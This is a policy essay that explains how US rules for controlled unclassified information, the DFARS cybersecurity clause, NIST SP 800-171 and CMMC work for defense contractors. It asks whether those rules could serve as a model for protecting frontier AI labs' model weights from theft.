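# Controlled unclassified information rules and CMMC as a model for securing AI labs

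## How the United States protects sensitive information that is not classified

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is the United States government's name for information that it does not classify but does not want to circulate freely. Private companies hold much of it. A firm that makes parts for a military aircraft needs the drawings, and a foreign air force could use the same drawings, so the government makes the firm protect them as a condition of the work. These rules reach many firms in defense alone. The Department of Defense (DoD, also called the Department of War since September 2025) relies on about 200,000 private companies, which together make up the defense industrial base, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office.

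These rules mostly do not cover frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, although foreign governments may want what the labs hold at least as much as the information the rules protect. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the labs' security as its own responsibility rather than leave it to business judgment. If the government took that advice, the defense rules would be an obvious precedent, since they already require private firms to secure unclassified material on their own computers.

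### Three tiers

Classified information gets the strictest protection. A 2009 executive order and the Atomic Energy Act require agencies to mark it and guard it against disclosure. A company that works with it needs government approval for its facilities, and its staff need personal security clearances. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acronyms and Definitions* for industrial security calls such a company a "cleared defense contractor".

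Ordinary commercial information, at the other end, consists of the designs, source code, customer lists and plans that a company produces for itself and keeps on its own systems. The company decides how well to guard this information, because no general federal rule sets a minimum level of security for it, though special laws cover a few kinds of data, such as medical records. The company can also sue someone who steals a trade secret.

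CUI lies between the two. It is unclassified information that the government holds, or that others hold or create for it, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to control. Federal contract information (FCI), a lower grade of the same tier, is non-public information that the government provides, or a company generates for it, under a contract, excluding simple payment details. According to GAO, since 2016 the government has imposed 15 security requirements on companies that hold FCI, and DoD has imposed 110 on contractors that hold CUI.

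This middle tier is distinctive because its rules bind private firms without requiring clearances or classified facilities. The government-wide rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), lets a person receive CUI if the sender reasonably expects that person to have a lawful government purpose for it. Paper documents outside a controlled area must stay under the holder's direct control or behind at least one physical barrier, and a locked drawer would seem to be enough. The requirements for computer systems are heavier, but a commercial firm can meet them without becoming a secure government site.

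### One drawing, from DoD to a machine shop

The regime depends on six linked elements: a legal basis, a designation, a technical standard, a contract clause, an assessment and a penalty. A hypothetical but ordinary case shows how they connect. DoD has an unclassified engineering drawing of a bracket for a military aircraft and hires a large manufacturer to supply the brackets. The manufacturer is the prime contractor, the company that signs with the government. It pays a machine shop with twenty employees to cut the metal. The shop is a subcontractor, so its agreement is with the manufacturer, and it may never deal with DoD.

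DoD first needs a law that lets it control the drawing. For technical information, that law is section 130 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. DoD's registry entry cites that section for a definition broad enough to include blueprints, drawings and software that someone could use to make or repair military equipment. An official's opinion that the drawing is sensitive is not enough, because the Code of Federal Regulations excludes an agency head's general discretion as a basis for CUI. It also forbids agencies to put their own controls on unclassified information outside the program.

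The next step is designation. The National Archives keeps a public registry of the categories agencies may use, and agencies may not invent others. The bracket drawing belongs to the category Controlled Technical Information. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* entry lists engineering drawings, executable code and source code among the examples. DoD marks the drawing with the category and with a distribution statement that limits who may have it. The manufacturer then knows, or should know, that this file needs different treatment from its other paperwork.

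The National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote a technical standard, NIST SP 800-171, for private systems that hold CUI. Revision 2, the version DoD enforces, contains the 110 requirements, which cover such things as who may log in, how the firm encrypts data and what network activity it records. Agencies may not treat a contractor's computers as government computers, and for most CUI they must use this standard when they set security requirements for those computers. The manufacturer, with its security department, therefore faces the same requirements as the shop, which may have one part-time technician.

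These requirements bind either company only after it signs an agreement, because the CUI rule applies directly only to federal agencies. If an agency has to share CUI and cannot get an agreement, it must tell the recipient that the government "strongly encourages" protecting the information, which is little more than a request. DoD makes protection mandatory through a clause from its procurement rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which requires the manufacturer to meet the standard and report certain cyber incidents. The manufacturer must then put the same duty into its contract with the shop, which contractors call flow-down. DoD therefore relies on one private company to bind another, and each further subcontractor adds a chance that someone will forget or ignore the clause.

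The shop scores its own compliance in a self-assessment every three years, with no outside check. It enters the score in a DoD database and affirms its compliance each year. It may leave some requirements unmet at first if it has a plan to meet them within 180 days. DoD designed its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a three-level program for checking contractors, to send an outside assessor to firms that hold defense-related CUI such as the bracket drawing. On July 13, 2026, DoD suspended the phase that would have made such assessments a general requirement, four months before it was due to begin. According to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, the department now relies on self-assessments and "select government-led assessments", which probably means that most small shops will not be checked by anyone outside the company.

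The penalty comes from other laws and from the contract itself. The CUI rule sets no fines and only requires agreements to state that misuse is subject to existing penalties. In practice, the shop faces two main risks. It cannot win a contract without the CMMC status that the contract calls for, and if it knowingly reports a false score to get paid, the government can sue under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages. The government can bring that suit only because the shop promised to meet a standard, and the shop made that promise because DoD had designated the drawing and put the clause in the contract.

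### Why model weights are worth stealing

For an AI lab, the nearest equivalent of the drawing is a model's weights, a very large file of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the model produces useful output. The finished weights encode what the model has learned, and whoever copies them can run the model.

RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government security specialists, for a study of how to protect model weights. It argued for starting with weights because stealing them avoids the cost of developing a model. To reproduce a leading model's weights legitimately, a rival needs enormous computing power, huge amounts of data and the developer's accumulated methods. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief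 needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and computers to run the model. The weights themselves may reveal the architecture, and RAND estimated that running the model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words of text.

A lab that sells access to a model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone who runs a stolen copy on private machines faces none of these controls, and the lab cannot recall the copy.

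The public evidence that states want what AI labs have is stronger than the evidence of how often they get it. On December 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the labs' "models, research, and people". The statement, quoted in Lotz (2026), gave no example. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Extraction usually means asking a model many questions and training another model on the answers, so the finding is evidence of motive, not of stolen weights. RAND counted one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both appeared online, and neither is a known case of espionage.

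Security specialists call this kind of attacker an advanced persistent threat, meaning a skilled, well-funded group, usually working for a state, that pursues one target over a long time. The government does not treat the 110 requirements that apply to the machine shop as sufficient against such a group. For critical CUI, DoD added 24 requirements from a separate list that NIST wrote with advanced persistent threats in mind.

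Weights suit rules of this kind because a lab can gather them on a few secured servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the research ideas behind a model, which travel in conversations, documents and people's heads. Weights are also bulky, running to terabytes in RAND's estimate, so a lab has a better chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them. But customers want to use the model at all hours, so a lab cannot lock the weights away as the machine shop could lock up its drawing once the brackets were done.

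### What the law asks of AI labs now

A lab that does no work for DoD has no duty comparable to the machine shop's. The definition of CUI excludes information that a private organization keeps in its own systems, unless it came from the government or was created for the government. A lab that trains a model with its own money, for its own customers, appears to fall within that exclusion. It has also signed no contract through which an agency could impose the standard. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization law, requires a security framework that covers model weights, but only for AI that DoD acquires and for companies with a DoD agreement to develop, deploy, store or host that AI.

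Elsewhere the federal approach is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk only as conditions on the government's access to the models, and it says it does not authorize mandatory licensing. A presidential memorandum of the same week directs defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that work could include shared information, joint testing and technical support. The framework may contain more than the order does, but outsiders could not check because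 the administration had not published it by mid-October, as Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out.

The Commerce Department briefly imposed a stricter rule on one of the leading labs. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department later withdrew the requirement, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. This kind of export control restricts who may receive a model but does not set a level of security against theft.

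State law comes closer. California requires large developers to disclose how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer by insiders or outsiders, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Illinois goes further, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, comply with it, and hire an independent auditor every year. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois law therefore has a legal basis, an assessment and a penalty, but no counterpart to the 110 requirements. The developer writes its own security practices and the auditor checks whether it followed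 them, so a lab that set itself weak standards could pass.

A federal version for AI labs would have to supply what is missing, and some of the parts might come from the defense rules. The technical standard looks easiest to borrow. The designation and the contract clause look harder, because both assume that the information or the work belongs in some sense to the government. Borrowing also makes sense only if the parts work where they are already in use, and there is reason to doubt that they do. GAO traces CMMC itself to a 2019 finding by DoD's inspector general that contractors did not consistently apply the rules they had agreed to. The questions for each part are therefore whether it could carry over to a company whose most valuable secret is its own, and whether it has worked in practice among defense contractors.

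## How scattered secrecy labels became one program, 2010 to 2016

Before 2010, DoD would have stamped the bracket drawing "For Official Use Only". The State Department used "Sensitive but Unclassified", and law enforcement agencies used "Law Enforcement Sensitive". Each agency chose its own labels and decided what readers had to do when they saw them. A 2009 report counted more than 100 such categories across the government, many without a clear public definition, according to the Center for Effective Government's *New Executive Order Reforms Controlled Unclassified Information*. Some came from a statute or regulation, and agencies had created others simply because they thought they needed them.

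An official who received a labeled document from another agency could not easily tell how to store it or who else was allowed to see it. As a result, some documents got too little protection and others reached too few people. SEJ's *Obama Announces Revamp of 'Controlled Unclassified' Info Stamp* (2010), a notice for environmental reporters, explained that officials often used these labels to withhold facts from the public, such as how many people a chemical plant endangered.

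### One list of categories

On November 4, 2010, President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13556, *Controlled Unclassified Information* (Federal Register, 2010). He called the existing labels an "inefficient, confusing patchwork" and complained that agencies often hid the policies behind them from the public. A 2008 presidential memorandum, which Obama's order rescinded, had already introduced a program under the same name.

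He gave every agency 180 days to review all its labels and send the National Archives a list of the categories it wanted to keep, with the legal basis for each. The Archives would approve the categories and publish them in a public registry. The National Coalition for History reported that the registry opened exactly a year after the order. Officials with significant doubt about whether information belonged in the program were to leave it out.

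Under the order, the Archives could reject labels that agencies had invented and could merge or rename categories, but it could not refuse a category that had a proper legal basis. The reform therefore made secrecy more uniform but did not necessarily reduce it.

The detailed rule took almost six years. The Archives published it on September 14, 2016, as part 2002 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the rule's preamble in the Federal Register, *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016), a few commenters, mostly academic and research institutions, had objected to the security requirements for outside organizations. But the Archives kept NIST SP 800-171 as the standard for those organizations.

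### From legal authority to decontrol

The process starts with the legal basis, which must require or specifically permit agencies to control a kind of information. A law can count as permitting control simply by exempting the information from disclosure or providing that an agency "may" release it. But agencies may not cite the Freedom of Information Act, the main federal law on public access to records, as their legal basis.

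An agency that finds an authority missing from the registry submits it to the Archives, whose Information Security Oversight Office runs the program. Each registry entry lists the category's legal basis, its marking, any special rules, and whether the information is CUI Basic or CUI Specified. Information is Basic if the underlying law requires protection without explaining how to provide it, and holders then follow one uniform set of controls. If the law sets out its own controls, the information is Specified and holders follow those instead. Where such a law covers only some points, such as who may see a document but not how to store it, the Basic controls apply to the rest. Specified controls can be stricter than Basic ones or just different.

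Controlled Technical Information, the bracket drawing's category, has its own handling rules. It covers data used to design, produce, operate or maintain equipment, if the data has a military or space application. DoD's technical information carries one of six lettered distribution statements, while other categories may carry a dissemination control from the Archives' list, such as "no foreign dissemination". Under statement A, anyone may have the document. Statement C limits it to government agencies and their contractors, and statement D to DoD and its contractors, so the machine shop could receive the drawing under either. Under statement B or E, the drawing would stay inside the government, and under F, the controlling office decides each further release.

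Next, someone has to designate the particular document by deciding that it fits a registry category, marking it "CUI" or "CONTROLLED", and showing which agency made the decision. DoD also asks for "CUI" at the top and bottom, and a block on the first page, called a designation indicator, that gives the responsible office, the category, any limits on sharing and a contact. Agencies may not use the marking to hide illegality or negligence, or to avoid embarrassment.

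Information that qualifies as CUI remains CUI even if nobody has labeled it, and a company that holds it must still protect it. In principle this closes a loophole, but it also makes the company answerable for the agency's failure to label the information.

Holders then have to protect the information and limit who sees it. The rule sets the confidentiality level for CUI Basic on computer systems at "moderate" or higher, moderate being the middle of three federal levels. An agency can require protection above moderate from an outside organization only through an agreement. Agencies should encourage access for anyone whose use serves a lawful government purpose. If an official has checked the agency's policy and still has significant doubt about adding a further limit on sharing, the official should not add it.

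Agencies should remove controls as soon as practicable once the information no longer needs them, and where feasible they should mark the document from the start with a date or event that ends control. Control can also end when the agency deliberately publishes the information, or when a holder asks for release and the agency agrees. A leak does not end control, so a contractor whose drawing has appeared on a foreign website must keep protecting its own copy. Holders who think a designation is wrong can challenge it, anonymously if they wish, but they must follow the marking until the agency answers. If they disagree with the answer, the dispute can go to the Archives, and then to the President through the White House budget office.

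### What the definition leaves out

To count as CUI under section 2002.4(h) of the rule, information needs a link to the government as well as a legal basis. Either the government created or possesses the information, or someone else created or possesses it for the government or on its behalf. Lawyers writing in The Government Contractor (2024) found this so broad that they advised readers to begin with what CUI is not.

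The definition excludes classified information. It also excludes information a private organization keeps in its own systems, unless that information came from, or was created or held for, an executive agency or someone acting for one.

The bracket manufacturer can have some designs that are CUI and others that are not. If it develops a better fastener with its own money and stores the design on its own servers, the design is not CUI, even if a foreign air force would find it useful. If DoD hires the manufacturer to develop the same fastener, the design is probably CUI even on the same servers, because it is military technical data created for an agency. The manufacturer might also send DoD its privately funded design to win a contract. The government's copy can then be CUI if a law protects it, for example as proprietary business information, but the original on the manufacturer's servers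 appears not to be CUI, because it never came from the government.

The outcome in these cases depends on where the information came from and for whom it was made, not on how much harm its theft would cause. That makes sense for a program meant to tidy up how agencies handle their own material, but it makes the program an awkward fit for protecting a private company's most dangerous secrets.

The rule also doesn't define the word "for", although its coverage depends partly on that word. It does define "on behalf of an agency", but narrowly. That phrase covers an organization that runs a computer system or keeps information in order to process, store or transmit federal information, and only if that work is more than incidental to supplying a product or service. A company that pays for a design partly from its own funds and partly from a government contract therefore has no formula for deciding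 whether the rule covers the design. A lab that adapted its model under a government contract would face the same difficulty.

### How well DoD marks its own documents

Every step after designation depends on officials recognizing and labeling CUI, and they were slow to start. DoD did not issue an instruction for the program until March 2020. In May 2021 it let four of its intelligence agencies keep using "For Official Use Only" on material they shared with other intelligence agencies and the congressional intelligence committees, because the Director of National Intelligence had not yet issued guidance. U.S. Space Command had no CUI program until April 2023.

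These dates come from the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Implementation and Oversight of the Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023). The auditors examined 300 documents that nine DoD organizations had identified as CUI. Of these, 139 had no CUI header and footer, and 145 had no designation indicator. E-mails were worse, with 27 of 31 lacking the header and footer, although that sample was tiny.

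The errors were concentrated in certain organizations. At an Army support command, all 44 documents lacked both the header and footer and the designation indicator. At the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, only one of 43 lacked the header and footer, and two lacked the designation indicator. Old software explains part of the difference. Several organizations had forms or databases that still inserted "For Official Use Only" automatically, and one Army system had no CUI option in its menu. In January 2021, the Army's training command asked for a CUI option in another database, and it told the auditors to expect one by the end of May 2025. Other staff forgot to mark documents or did not know that drafts needed marking.

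Contractors did much better. Of 103 documents at three companies, three had no header and footer and one had no designation indicator. But 39 of the documents had come from DoD, so the evidence about contractors' own marking comes from 64 documents at two companies.

The auditors did not choose their samples to represent all of DoD, so the percentages describe only the documents they reviewed. Because they began with documents already identified as CUI, they could not count CUI that nobody had recognized. They also did not test whether each document deserved the label, so the audit raises excessive marking as a concern but does not measure it. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the audit partly because it suspected officials of restricting documents without good reason. The deputy head of DoD's testing office warned that automatic marking tools, which the auditors recommended,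 might lead staff to keep labeling documents that did not need it.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026) offers some evidence of excessive restrictions. It reexamined more than 100 documents from four earlier reviews of military aid to Ukraine and sorted them into 40 types. Of these, 28 had no designation indicator or still carried the old DoD label. The other 12 all had an extra limit on sharing, though the program treats such limits as exceptions. Eight of the 12 allowed only federal employees, or only federal employees and contractors, to see the document. As DoD's registry describes them, those limits exclude Congress.

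DoD's guidance may have encouraged this. One training aid explained that a document without a sharing limit is open to anyone with a lawful government purpose, but DoD's website counted a missing limit as a marking error. Officials who wanted to avoid errors therefore had a reason to add one.

DoD's organizations reported that 9 percent of more than 48,000 documents from 2023 and 11 percent of 26,000 from 2024 had no designation indicator. The inspector general had found 48 percent in 2023. The inspector general reviewed different documents, so the gap does not prove that anyone misreported, but the inspector general's staff took it as a sign that the problem was more widespread than the official figures suggested. By January 2026, seven of the eight recommendations that the 2023 audit made to the responsible under secretary were still open.

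Missing and unnecessary CUI labels can both cost contractors money. A company that receives unlabeled CUI may break the rules without knowing it. A company that receives needlessly labeled material may spend heavily to secure it, or may decide to secure everything to be safe. The National Law Review reported that concern about CMMC because its assessments cover a company's whole computer system, while a CUI designation applies only to particular information.

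### A clause for every agency's contractors

The 2016 rule binds companies only through agreements, so the government had to write the rule's duties into its contracts. DoD had its own clause for this, but ten years after the rule, civilian agencies still had no equivalent in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal purchasing. The council that maintains the FAR opened a case with a 2017 number but did not publish a proposal in the Federal Register (2025) until January 15, 2025.

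That draft would have required contractors to report actual or suspected CUI incidents within eight hours. After industry objected, the council published a revised version on June 23, 2026, as part of a wider rewrite of the purchasing rules, with comments due a month later. Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) describes the revised version as a government-wide framework that would bring civilian agencies' contractors under obligations traditionally placed on defense contractors.

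Starks (2026) reported in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* that the revised text allows 72 hours from discovery. The Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 days. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed the longer period but noted that companies would still have to report to a separate contact at each agency.

The more important change for the marking problem is a standard form on which the agency would list the CUI involved in a contract. The contractor would have to protect only what the form lists, according to Snodgrass (2026) in *CMMC Update*, a consultant's newsletter. Contractors would no longer be answerable for CUI that the agency failed to identify. This is a sensible repair, but it relies on the same officials who left the designation indicator off nearly half of the documents in the 2023 sample. Any CUI they leave off the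 form would have no contractual protection. Two days after the proposal appeared, Kyzer (2026) wrote in *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved* that contractors were still struggling with what they must protect and who must identify it.

The proposal would also leave different versions of the security standard in force. Snodgrass reports that the proposal requires Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171, while DoD enforces Revision 2 and the 2016 rule still refers to the original 2015 version. A company that works for both DoD and a civilian agency might have to satisfy two versions. The council also had not settled how far the government should check compliance or when to require the stricter controls in NIST SP 800-172. Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Gives Contractors a Second Opportunity to Comment* lists both among the questions open for comment.

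The rule was still pending on October 7, 2026. Procurement lawyers told Starks that the final version could come by the end of the year, and probably would before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Until it takes effect, companies outside defense have only the obligations to the government that each agency has written into its agreements with them.

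## Contract clauses and the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, 2013 to 2017

When DoD put its own cybersecurity clause into its contracts in 2013, hackers had been taking military design data from its suppliers for years. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, began targeting American companies in 2008, according to court filings cited in VOA's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty in US to Computer Hacking Conspiracy*. Two hackers he directed stole some 630,000 files from Boeing over several years, according to Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations. Courthouse News reported that the stolen files totaled 65 gigabytes and included data on the C-17, a military transport aircraft. Chinese military officers took part in the conspiracy, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*, which announced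 Su's 46-month prison term.

This case shows the two problems that the clause addresses. Boeing was responsible for defending its own networks, and DoD could not work out what it had lost unless the company noticed the theft and reported it. The case probably did not prompt the first version of the clause, since Su's bail hearing in Vancouver took place in July 2014.

### What the clause requires

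The 2013 version of the clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, covered only technical information with a military or space use, and it took its security measures from the catalogue that federal agencies use for their own computers. No standard for private systems existed yet. NIST released the first public draft of one, *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Information Systems and Organizations*, in November 2014 and the finished standard, SP 800-171, in 2015. DoD then rewrote the clause around SP 800-171, extended it to other kinds of CUI, and issued a final version in 2016.

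The later text of the clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), protects "covered defense information", which is CUI that DoD supplied for work under a contract or that the contractor received, developed or used in doing that work. The bracket drawing qualifies because DoD supplied it. The machine shop's own process sheet for cutting the bracket probably qualifies too, because the shop wrote it to do the job and the clause lists process sheets as an example of technical information.

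Any unclassified contractor system that holds such information needs "adequate security", meaning protection in proportion to the likelihood and consequences of a loss. At a minimum, the contractor must meet SP 800-171, and it must add further measures if it reasonably decides that it needs them. It can also ask DoD's chief information officer to agree that a requirement does not apply, or that some other measure works equally well. Systems that a contractor runs on the government's behalf follow different security terms, set elsewhere in the contract.

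A contractor that discovers a cyber incident has 72 hours to report it to DoD. The definition of an incident includes a "potentially adverse effect" on a system or its data, so the contractor cannot wait for proof that someone took a file. It must also search for evidence of what the intruder reached, including specific computers, servers and user accounts. Filing the report requires a DoD-approved digital certificate, which a small company would be wise to get in advance. The 72 hours start only at discovery, and a company with poor monitoring may never discover an incident.

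DoD tries not to punish companies for reporting incidents. Its current procurement rules, in the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), tell officials who manage contracts that a reported incident is not, by itself, evidence of inadequate security.

After the report, the contractor must keep complete copies of the affected systems and relevant network traffic records for at least 90 days, while DoD decides whether it wants them. If the contractor isolates malicious software, it must send a sample to DoD's Cyber Crime Center. DoD can demand further access for forensic analysis and can use the evidence to assess the damage. It must protect the contractor's trade secrets in that material, but it may share them outside the department for purposes such as counterintelligence investigations. An AI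 lab under the same clause would have to give government investigators access to the systems around its most valuable asset.

A contractor that stores covered information with an outside cloud provider must also ensure that the provider meets requirements equivalent to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud services, and complies with the clause's terms on reporting, evidence and access. A contractor with twenty employees has little power to negotiate with a large cloud company, so in practice it has to find a provider that already offers those terms. If the same rule applied to AI labs, a lab that kept its model weights on rented servers would have more bargaining power.

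Finally, flow-down means the contractor must include the clause in any subcontract that involves covered information or support critical to military operations, changing only the names of the parties. The manufacturer decides whether the material it sends the shop still counts as covered information, and can consult DoD if it is unsure. If the shop has an incident, it reports directly to DoD and gives the manufacturer the report number. DoD leaves the clause out of contracts solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items, such as standard bolts from a catalogue. A lab that sold DoD the same model access it sells to everyone might try to claim that exemption.

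### How NIST arrived at the requirements

Federal agencies choose security measures for their own systems from NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of what NIST calls controls. The catalogue has ready-made selections, or baselines, for different degrees of harm. Ross, Viscuso and colleagues (2016) describe how they turned one of these baselines into a standard for companies in *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations*, the first revision of SP 800-171. They started with the moderate baseline and removed some of its controls. They chose that baseline, which is for information whose disclosure could have a "serious adverse effect", because the CUI rule requires at least that level of confidentiality.

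NIST SP 800-171 omits controls from the moderate baseline that only the government could carry out, such as accepting federal identity cards, and controls that do not bear directly on confidentiality. The baseline has 22 entries for contingency planning, on matters such as alternate sites and emergency communications. SP 800-171 keeps only the one on system backups, because a backup is another copy of the sensitive information. It also omits fire protection and emergency power.

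Another group of cuts is harder to defend. Ross and colleagues removed controls that they expected companies to carry out routinely without being told to, including a written incident response plan, intrusion alarms, and independent assessors to check whether security measures work. The standard therefore requires a company to assess its own controls periodically but not to bring in anyone else. They did warn that the remaining requirements cover only part of what a comprehensive security program needs, and urged companies to look at the full baseline.

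The focus on confidentiality also leaves a gap for AI, because an attacker who secretly alters a model's weights, rather than copying them, compromises their integrity. Ross and colleagues point out that many of the same controls would help against tampering, but they did not choose the requirements for that purpose.

The requirements apply only to the parts of a network that hold CUI or protect the parts that do. A company can put its CUI in a separate zone behind a firewall and leave the rest of its network unchanged, which may be the cheapest way to comply. A lab could put the servers that hold its weights in a similar zone. Some equipment cannot meet every requirement even inside the zone. NIST's examples include computer numerical control machines, the computer-guided cutters that the shop would probably use for the bracket. A company can record a lasting exception for such a machine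 in its security plan.

### The 14 families

The 110 requirements fall into 14 families. NIST (2020) changed none of them when it issued Revision 2. Most are a single sentence long.

| Family | Requirements | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Access control | 22 | Limit failed login attempts |
| Awareness and training | 3 | Teach staff to recognize signs of an insider threat |
| Audit and accountability | 9 | Synchronize clocks so that log entries match |
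| Configuration management | 9 | Control the software that users install |
| Identification and authentication | 11 | Store passwords only in cryptographically protected form |
| Incident response | 3 | Test the company's ability to respond |
| Maintenance | 6 | Wipe CUI from equipment before off-site repair |
| Media protection | 9 | Wipe or destroy storage media before disposal |
| Personnel security | 2 | Screen people before giving them access |
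| Physical protection | 6 | Escort visitors |
| Risk assessment | 3 | Scan for known vulnerabilities |
| Security assessment | 4 | Write and update a system security plan |
| System and communications protection | 16 | Separate public-facing servers from internal networks |
| System and information integrity | 7 | Scan downloaded files for malicious code |

Access control and communications protection account for more than a third of the 110 requirements. Only two requirements cover personnel security, and these offer little protection against an insider working for a foreign government, because the one on screening does not specify how deeply a company should look into a person's background.

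Under requirement 3.1.5, a company must apply the principle of least privilege, which means that each account can do only what its user's job requires. At the shop, a machinist could open the bracket drawing but could not create accounts or turn off logging. The technician who can do those things must use an ordinary account for other work, such as reading email. An attacker who tricks the technician into opening a malicious attachment then gets only the powers of the ordinary account.

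Requirement 3.5.3, on multifactor authentication, is meant to protect against stolen passwords. Users must prove their identity with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a security key; and something about their bodies, such as a fingerprint. A password and a PIN are not enough, because the user knows both. Administrators need multifactor authentication for every login, but other users need it only when they log in over a network, so a machinist can log in to a stand-alone computer with just a password.

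Under requirement 3.3.1, the company must create and keep audit logs, the records of activity on its systems, "to the extent needed" to investigate and report unauthorized activity. Under the next requirement, it must be able to trace each action to an individual user, which rules out a shared login on the shop floor. If someone copies the drawing, the company should be able to find out whose account was used. The standard sets no retention period for the logs, so a company that deletes them after a few weeks could lose the evidence of an intrusion that began months earlier.

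Requirement 3.13.1, on boundary protection, calls for monitoring and controlling traffic at the outer edge of the network and at important divisions inside it. Under requirement 3.13.6, the company should block all traffic by default and allow only the connections it has approved. This applies to outgoing traffic as well as incoming, which matters because an intruder still has to get stolen files out of the network.

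Some companies wrongly believe they meet requirement 3.13.11, on encryption. Any encryption they use to protect CUI must be "FIPS-validated", meaning that the particular encryption component has passed testing against a Federal Information Processing Standard, so a sound algorithm in an untested product is not enough. The requirement applies only where a company uses encryption to protect CUI. Other requirements make encryption mandatory for CUI on laptops and phones, and for CUI in transit unless physical safeguards protect it. Companies can protect files stored on a server in other ways, such as by keeping them offline.

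Under requirement 3.14.1, companies must correct system flaws "in a timely manner", but they decide what is timely. Much of the standard is worded this loosely. This lets a twenty-person shop and a large manufacturer comply in different ways, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to show that either has failed.

### A deadline that companies could meet on paper

The clause required contractors to implement the standard as soon as practical and no later than December 31, 2017. For contracts awarded before October of that year, they also had to notify DoD of any requirements they had not yet met within 30 days of the award. A company that had met only 70 of the 110 requirements by December 31 would seem to have missed the deadline.

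But the standard allowed for unfinished work. A company must write a system security plan explaining how it meets the requirements or intends to, and a plan of action for those it does not yet meet. Both documents are among the 110 requirements. A company without multifactor authentication could document a plan to install it later and still claim to be following the standard.

The standard did not limit the number of unfinished items or set a deadline for them. The company could choose the format and level of detail of its security plan, and was to submit its plans only if an agency asked.

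The idea behind this was reasonable. Few small firms could meet every requirement at once, and an honest list of gaps would help an agency decide whether to trust a company with CUI. Ross and colleagues wrote that agencies may treat the plans as "critical inputs" to that decision. This works only if someone at the agency asks for the plans and reads them.

It also depends on companies using the plans as NIST intended, for "individual, isolated, or temporary deficiencies". Forty missing requirements hardly fit that description, and the clause required contractors to implement the standard, not just plan to. A strict reader could therefore say that many companies that complied only on paper were in breach. But the clause did not require anyone to inspect the company before or after the deadline, and DoD started collecting compliance scores only later. Until then, DoD had mainly the company's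 word. Under a companion notice dated October 2016, a company represented that it would implement the standard by the deadline by submitting a bid.

### Revision 3, and why DoD has not adopted it

In May 2024, NIST replaced Revision 2 with a new version of *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024). The new version has 97 requirements in 17 families, according to *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance*, a guide from the compliance software company Drata. The total is lower because NIST combined requirements, which does not mean that companies have less to do. The three added families cover planning, the acquisition of systems and services, and supply-chain risk.

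NIST also changed its grounds for cutting controls. It used to cut some because it assumed companies would do them without instruction, but that ground is no longer on the list reproduced by COGR, an association of research institutions. Instead, NIST can leave out a control if related controls adequately cover its outcome.

Revision 3 replaces some loose wording with blanks, called organization-defined parameters, that an agency can fill in. Revision 2 requires companies only to "limit unsuccessful logon attempts". Revision 3 sets the limit as a maximum number of attempts within a specific period, and the agency can choose both values. If the agency doesn't fill in a blank, the company chooses the value.

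An assessor can check a number more easily than a word like "timely". An agency can also tighten a requirement without waiting for NIST to rewrite the standard, which would be useful if the government wanted stricter settings for model weights than for bracket drawings. But two agencies can choose different numbers, so a company that works for both may have to follow the stricter one everywhere or keep separate systems.

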